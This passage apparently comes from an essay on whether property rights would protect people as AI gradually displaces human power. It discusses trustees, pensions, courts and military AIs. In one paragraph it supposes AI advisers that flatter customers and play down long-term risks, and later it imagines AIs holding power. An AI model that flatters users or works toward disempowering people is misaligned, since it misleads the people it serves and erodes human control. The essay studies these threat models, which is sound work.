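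Defenders of the theory reply that someone can formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money in the king's name, but the king cannot decide how to spend it. Critics answer that Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of power. Both sides have a point, and the royal family did keep a great deal of property after losing power.

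People might also choose bad advisers. Davidson, making the best case he can for the theory, imagines customers who prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Companies compete to supply such AIs, and the people who want honest ones become a shrinking minority. This seems plausible, since a parent who doesn't want to read a trust's accounts can already settle for the trustee's reassuring letters.

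A more optimistic view is that existing property rights would carry over. AI companies currently train models to follow written rules, which include respecting the law, and the people who control the companies are mostly rich and have little reason to abolish ownership. But training models this way gives great power to whoever can change the rules. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* expects the most dangerous AIs to come from armies and police forces, which need systems that can plan against opponents. The commenter also says these forces exist mainly to maintain the existing order. Their AIs would protect owners for as long as they kept to that purpose.

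The dispute was still open in August 2026, when *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticised the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for all assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption matters for property because owners who could still vote might slow AI down once they began to lose money. But pension savers in Argentina and Hungary gave up their accounts with little protest, so a gradual loss might not provoke owners to act in time.

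### Which protections would weaken first

Compulsion would probably weaken first as a protection against the state. Governments have strong military reasons to automate force, and when a ruler ignores the courts, the last obstacle is people refusing to carry out orders. Compulsion might at first protect owners better against other private parties, since an automated bailiff could recover a child's money from a thieving trustee more quickly.

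A pensioner would still have the legal right to vote, but a government that no longer needed her children's taxes or cooperation would lose less by ignoring her vote. Judges might protect owners for longer than legislators would, because companies want predictable rulings in their own disputes. Owners should find it easier to notice violations of their rights and complain about them, as long as they have honest AI advisers and the right to bring a case.

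If AIs held power, they might keep many of the rules they needed for dealing with one another. AIs that lent to one another would want reliable registers of ownership and a rule like the one that keeps a trust's assets away from the trustee's creditors. AIs that invested together would want protection against underpriced share issues and looting by managers. Human shareholders would also benefit if the same rules covered them.

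Protections designed for human weakness are less useful to AIs. AIs would have no obvious need for parents to represent children in court, for pensions that rise with food prices, or for a state that enforces a dead donor's gift to a school. Families could still look after their own members, but a daughter who caught her brother stealing would need a court willing to hear her case.

Guardianship might be an exception. An AI that owned assets and expected to be switched off for a year would be as unable to manage them as a person in a coma. It would want somebody to manage its property honestly and somebody else to check the accounts. Humans would benefit if AIs required this for any owner who cannot act, but not if they required it only for AIs.
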